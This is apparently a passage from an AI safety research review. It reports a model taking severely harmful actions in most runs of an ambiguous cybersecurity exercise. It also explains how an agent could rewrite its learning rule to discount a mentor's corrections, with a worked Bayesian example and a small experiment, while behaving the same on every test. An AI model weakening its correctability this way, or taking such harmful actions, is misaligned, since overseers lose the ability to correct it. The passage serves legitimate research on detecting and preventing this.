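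Tests before release did not reveal the problem. None of them included a cybersecurity exercise in which some signs suggested the setting was real, others suggested it was simulated, and there was no permitted way to succeed. An average over test environments gives no information about a kind of environment that was not tested, no matter how many environments it covers. Anthropic has since built such an exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

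### Agents that change how they learn

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) point out in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that regret guarantees assume a specified update rule and hypothesis class. Some future systems may be able to rewrite their own learning algorithms. Such an agent might make its update rule less sensitive to correction, or remove the hypotheses that a correction would have supported, while behaving the same on every current test.

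Suppose each correction from a mentor doubles the odds that some behaviour is forbidden. Under Bayes' rule, 20 corrections should raise the odds by a factor of about a million. If the agent edits its update rule to raise the likelihood of each correction to the power 0.1, the same 20 corrections raise the odds only fourfold. The agent still updates after every correction, but a guarantee that depends on Bayes' rule no longer applies to it.

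Wang and colleagues argue that an agent may have a reason to make such a change, because corrections can reduce the reward it expects. In a small experiment on artificial data, they trained one classifier up to a fixed limit and another well beyond it, then gave both the same correction. Accuracy before the correction was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The correction improved accuracy on related examples by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second, a difference much smaller than the reported spread in either figure. Neither classifier modified itself. Their argument doesn't depend on this experiment, but the experiment adds little evidence that trained agents would behave this way.

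A theorist could bring self-modification back within the theory by treating each edit the agent makes to itself as an action in the environment. An edit that permanently stops the agent from learning is then a trap, as Kosoy suggests, so a regret bound that assumes no traps doesn't cover the agent. Wang and colleagues propose an outside check that rejects any edit that makes the agent too hard to correct. The check would have to run somewhere the agent can't edit, since otherwise the agent could rewrite it to approve its own changes.
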